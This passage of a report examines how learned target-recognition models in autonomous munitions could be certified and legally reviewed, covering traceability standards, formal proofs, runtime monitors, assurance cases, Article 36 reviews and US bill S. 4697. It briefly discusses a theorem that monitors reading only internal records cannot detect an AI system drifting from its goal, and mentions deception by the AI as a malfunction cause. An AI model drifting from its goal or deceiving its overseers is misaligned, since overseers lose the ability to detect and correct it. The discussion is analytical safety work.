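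Suppose an autopilot must disconnect when the pilot pushes the control column with a force of more than 100 newtons. Engineers split this into smaller requirements, such as reading the force sensor 50 times a second and comparing each reading with 100. Programmers write a few lines of code for each requirement, and testers try forces of 99 and 101 newtons. At level A, the manufacturer must trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a requirement counts against the software even if it works correctly. Such code might do something nobody asked for, and an inspector can find it by reading the program, before it causes trouble.

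Tracing each requirement to the code that implements it does not work for a trained model. No line of code implements a requirement such as "must not attack farm vehicles", and an inspector cannot match any one of the model's millions of weights to a requirement. Tests that run every line of code also lose most of their value, because processing a single photograph may be enough to run every line.

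Zietsman, whose paper promotes his own framework for checking AI instructions, also blames the problem on the fact that AI outputs can vary. But even if a detector's outputs never vary, its weights cannot be traced back to requirements. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, argues that certification authorities need explanations from AI systems to scrutinise them. An explanation of why a model classified one vehicle as a tank would help an inspector, but it would cover only that decision, whereas a traced line of code covers every input that reaches it.

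### Aviation standards for machine learning in 2026

Aviation bodies were still drafting new rules for learned software in 2026. EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, aimed to finish one of them, ED-324, in December, according to Zietsman. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency had proposed guidance on how to show that AI in aviation is trustworthy.

ED-324 would replace each part of DO-178C that does not work for a trained model. Developers would provide a complete description of the conditions of use, much like an operating envelope, instead of a complete set of requirements. They would trace which data produced which version of the model instead of tracing code, and they would give statistical limits on the model's performance instead of showing that the software behaves exactly as specified.

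These changes would have helped in the harvester case. A proper description of a farming valley would mention harvest time, and the data records would show that the training images contained no harvesters. But a perfect record of where the weights came from does not establish how the model behaves, and establishing the statistical limits still takes the same large number of varied trials. Armed forces would also have to account for enemies who repaint vehicles to fool the software, a problem civil pilots do not normally face.

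### Proof about a bounded set of inputs

A test checks a network on one input at a time, while a formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once if engineers can define the set.

Take a toy network that looks at two pixels with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$. It computes $h = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - x_2)$, and its score for "tank" exceeds its score for "truck" by

$$d = h - 0.5\,x_1.$$

For a photograph with $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$, $d$ is 0.7, so the network outputs "tank". If each pixel can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the smallest possible value of $2x_1 - x_2$ is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.7$, and the largest possible value of $0.5x_1$ is 0.35. So $d$ is at least 0.35, and the network outputs "tank" for every photograph in that range.

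The true minimum of $d$ is 0.45. The calculation gave a lower figure because it combined two worst cases that cannot occur together, one with $x_1$ at 0.5 and the other with $x_1$ at 0.7. In a deep network this imprecision builds up from layer to layer, so this quick method often fails to prove true properties. More exact methods can take far too long on large networks.

The result holds regardless of how often particular inputs occur. But it requires the weapon's processor to do the arithmetic assumed in the proof, including the rounding, so shrinking the model afterwards can invalidate the result.

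The bigger difficulty is choosing which inputs a proof should cover. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could write "the other aircraft is far away and much slower" as ranges of numbers. Engineers cannot define all photographs of harvesters this way. They can prove that small changes in brightness will not alter the model's answer for a given photograph, but if the model mistakes a harvester for a tank, the same proof may show that it will keep making that mistake when the brightness changes slightly.

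### A simple monitor that overrides the model

With runtime assurance, engineers can certify the simple monitoring program by traditional methods and leave the learned model out of the proof.

Suppose a drone flies at 40 metres per second and must stay inside a boundary. If it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs $40^2 / (2 \times 8) = 100$ metres to stop. A half-second delay adds 20 metres, and a position error of up to 15 metres brings the total to 135. If the monitor takes over whenever the drone comes within 135 metres of the boundary, the drone will not cross it, even if the model issues the worst possible commands.

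The proof fails if any of those figures is wrong. An enemy could use false satellite navigation signals to shift the drone's estimated position by 500 metres, and a strong tailwind could lengthen the braking distance. The monitor also needs a safe action to take. A drone that can hover or turn round has one, but a munition in the last second of its dive may not.

### Limits on area, time and targets

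A geographic limit restricts where a weapon can do harm, but it does not ensure that the weapon chooses the right target. For example, a valley might contain 20 tanks and 20 harvesters, spread evenly. A munition's model correctly classifies all the tanks but also classifies six of the harvesters as tanks. The munition attacks the first vehicle classified as a tank, which is equally likely to be any of the 26. A verified boundary keeps the munition away from a village five kilometres outside the valley, but the munition still has a 6 in 26 chance (23%) of attacking a harvester inside it.

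If the commander halves the area, it contains ten tanks and ten harvesters, and the model mistakes three of the harvesters for tanks. Fewer farmers are at risk, but the chance that any given attack is on a harvester is still 3 in 13, or 23%. To lower it, the commander needs to know where the harvesters are and search elsewhere, for example only along a military road. The boundary must also allow for warhead fragments, which can travel beyond the area where the munition is permitted to strike.

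Time limits help by ending a search before the commander's information is too old. A lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 17 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a picture showing an empty valley may be badly out of date before a 20-minute search ends. With a two-minute limit, the lorry would travel less than two kilometres during the search.

A limit on target types is weaker than a limit on time or area, because a clock or a navigation receiver can't enforce it. If the permitted target is "tanks", the weapon relies on its own model to identify them, so the limit fails whenever the model mistakes something else for a tank. A second sensor can help. A weapon that attacks only sources of a particular military radar signal will ignore a harvester that transmits nothing, even if its camera model classifies the harvester as a tank.

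### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument. For the claim that a munition is acceptably safe for attacking tanks in a named desert, it might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of its attacks in that desert hit something other than a tank | Independent trials in varied scenes |
| It stays inside the approved area | Proof about the monitor |
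| Staff can tell when the area no longer matches the approved conditions | Exercises with the officers who will use it |
| Each munition carries the tested weights | A digital fingerprint of the model file |

Setting out the argument lets a critic see which claims the conclusion depends on, but it does not make those claims more likely to be true. Even if each of four claims has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

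People who write assurance cases usually want the system to pass, and this can defeat the purpose of the case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the work had been undermined because people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent reviewer with time to look for missing claims is therefore at least as important as the format of the case. In the harvester case, such a reviewer might have asked why the argument did not mention farm vehicles.

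### Approvals that expire

An approval is evidence about one model in one setting, so an authority can make it lapse when either changes. Aviation already does this for the software tools that engineers use during certification. Zietsman describes how the rules in a companion standard, DO-330, distinguish three situations. The last column shows how the rules would apply, by analogy, to a munition.

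| What has changed | Rule in DO-330 | Example for a munition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The approval stands | Same weights, same desert |
| Only the surroundings | It stands if the applicant shows that they are equivalent | Same weights, another desert |
| The tool itself | The applicant must requalify whatever the change affects | Retrained weights |

The main strength of these rules is that the applicant has to prove equivalence. An army that moved its munition from desert to farmland, for example, would have to show that the old test results still apply. Retraining is harder because engineers cannot easily limit a new test to "whatever the change affects".

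Software can detect a changed model with near certainty by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the approved one. It can't detect a change in the operating environment as reliably, so an expiry date on the approval is a useful fallback.

Frequent updates are a serious practical problem for certification. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software-Defined Defence* that armed forces buy platforms over decades, while the AI models on board need to change within days or hours. Certification that keeps pace with such changes is still one of their goals for 2027 to 2029. If a unit retrains its model every week and each approval takes ten days, the unit will have replaced each model before it is approved.

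An authority could instead approve a plan for changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical software. Developers might be allowed to add training pictures of known vehicles if the new model passes a fixed test, while a new type of target would require a full review. This approach relies heavily on the fixed test, which becomes less informative each time developers use it.

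### What an impossibility theorem leaves open

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) states a theorem that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether the system will keep its goal forever, given its description. This seems at first to make certification and legal review futile.

The argument uses the halting problem. For any computer program, one can build a system that runs the program and switches to a different goal if the program ever stops. An algorithm that could predict the switch in every such system could also predict whether any given program will stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

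The theorem covers classes of systems that include all of these constructions, and it concerns their behaviour over an unlimited future. It does not rule out certifying more restricted systems. A detector with fixed weights does the same finite number of calculations on every picture and then stops, so in principle someone could check every possible picture. There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-megapixel grey images with 256 levels of brightness, so nobody could do this in practice, but the obstacle is the amount of work, not the halting problem. Engineers can also choose a design that makes the question easy to answer. For example, if a munition keeps its target list in memory that its software cannot alter, an inspector can establish that the list will stay the same throughout a 30-minute flight.

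Another result in the paper is more relevant to weapons. If two runs of a system leave identical internal records but the system drifted from its goal in only one, a monitor that reads only those records cannot judge both runs correctly. The same reasoning applies to targets. If a bus looks the same on camera whether it carries soldiers or schoolchildren, no program that uses only the picture can be right about both cases. Someone has to supply other information, such as a report from an observer at the bus stop.

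Li and colleagues conclude that setting and revising a system's purposes requires human judgement, although machines can do routine checks. That conclusion depends on their view that authority over a system's goals belongs to people and institutions, because the theorem alone would not establish the conclusion.

### Weapons review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. The Article 36 duty falls on states, not manufacturers, and covers states that buy weapons as well as those that develop them. A buying state cannot simply adopt the selling state's conclusion,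 because the two may have joined different treaties.

Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with blinding lasers, and whether it causes unnecessary suffering or severe, lasting damage to the environment. They also ask whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. For a munition with an ordinary warhead and a learned detector, the review depends almost entirely on this last question. A reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with restrictions, such as "not within two kilometres of a town".

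The intended circumstances of use determine which test data matter to a legal review. In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby explains that a reviewer does not have to consider circumstances in which the state does not plan to use the weapon. A review for use in open desert can therefore ignore harvesters. He concludes that trials must reproduce the kinds, sources and quantities of data that the system will process, and the tasks it will receive. A lawyer who sees "2% false detections" should therefore ask which vehicles were present in the test and how many were tanks.

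Boothby also wants testers to check whether a system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. He writes that testers need a complete list of possible causes of malfunction, from hacking and corrupted software to bias and deception by the AI. No tester could know that such a list was complete. A munition that mislabels a harvester may also be working as designed, and it would then issue no warning.

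He suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness for different uses of AI, which reviewers would then apply. This would give lawyers something definite to check, but no state appears to have published such a threshold.

What a legal review can add also depends on the time available. In his September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth expects legal reviews within about ten days of receipt of the necessary information. The official release, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reposted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that parts of the department will share completed reviews. A reviewer can read a trial report in ten days but can rarely have the trial repeated. A reviewer who finds a gap would have to insist that the information is incomplete and the ten days have not yet begun.

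Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define how much an existing weapon must change to count as new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review, and Boothby writes that a change in the intended circumstances or manner of use requires further legal advice. Neither gives a test for when retraining requires a new review, and a lawyer needs new measurements to tell how much a retrained model has changed.

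### Whether existing review is enough

Russia argued in Geneva that existing law is enough. The case for this view is that Article 36 already covers every new weapon, whatever its technology. A reviewer can demand any data the legal question requires, restrict a munition to open sea and reopen the review after a change. States that neglect these reviews today might also neglect a new duty.

Critics reply that each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or require publication, and researchers have confirmed regular reviews in only a small minority of states. Two armies could therefore examine the same munition and reach opposite conclusions without anyone noticing. The article doesn't expressly require monitoring after approval. A state might also claim that software such as Maven is not a "weapon, means or method of warfare" because it only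 proposes targets.

The first view is persuasive on the legal question, which is broad enough to cover distribution shift, retraining and automation bias, but it is much weaker on evidence. To answer the question properly for a learned weapon, a state needs independent test data, a defined operating envelope and a rule for when retraining triggers a new review. A careful state can adopt all of these under existing law, but other states cannot tell whether it has.

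### The US Senate bill S. 4697

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June 2026. It would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could not change those parts by memo. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that three days earlier, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI and to update the directive within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since.

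The bill combines several of the tools above. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones that use AI to recommend, prioritise or attack targets. It adopts the directive's limits on time and area, its senior reviews before development and fielding, and its requirement to review weapons again after material changes. A named commander would be accountable for each attack or class of attacks, and the system would keep records of its target data and logic. Trials would have to include realistic civilian presence and activity, so they might have included harvesters.

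Another clause bars an unmanned weapon that has lost its communications link from attacking targets, or classes of targets, that an authorised operator had not already selected. The wording could mean that selecting "tanks" as a class is enough, and the munition in the harvester case could then go on searching the valley alone. It could also mean that the operator must select particular tanks, which would rule out most autonomous attacks under jamming.

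Most of the bill would not apply to cyber weapons, mines or systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets, although the testing requirements do not have the same exemptions. Supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases would not need the senior review unless they operate over densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. It is unclear whether the bill would cover Maven, which recommends weapons as well as identifying targets but might not count as a weapon system.

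Like the directive, the bill sets no error rate. Its rules for weapons already in service are also contradictory. The defense secretary would have to stop using any that do not comply, but would also have to give Congress a justification, "if any", for continuing to use them.

The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee the day Schiff introduced it, and LegiScan's *Votes* page lists no votes on it. The committee instead put rules on autonomous weapons into its annual defence bill, based mainly on a proposal by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), that text would also write the existing review process into law and create a record of failures and near misses. It gives a central role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation,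 whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The committee's defence bill has stalled too. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that an attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed in July by 50 votes to 46; it needed 60. The House passed its own version that month, and in November committee staff were still negotiating a compromise. Any bill, including S. 4697, will expire if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the committee.
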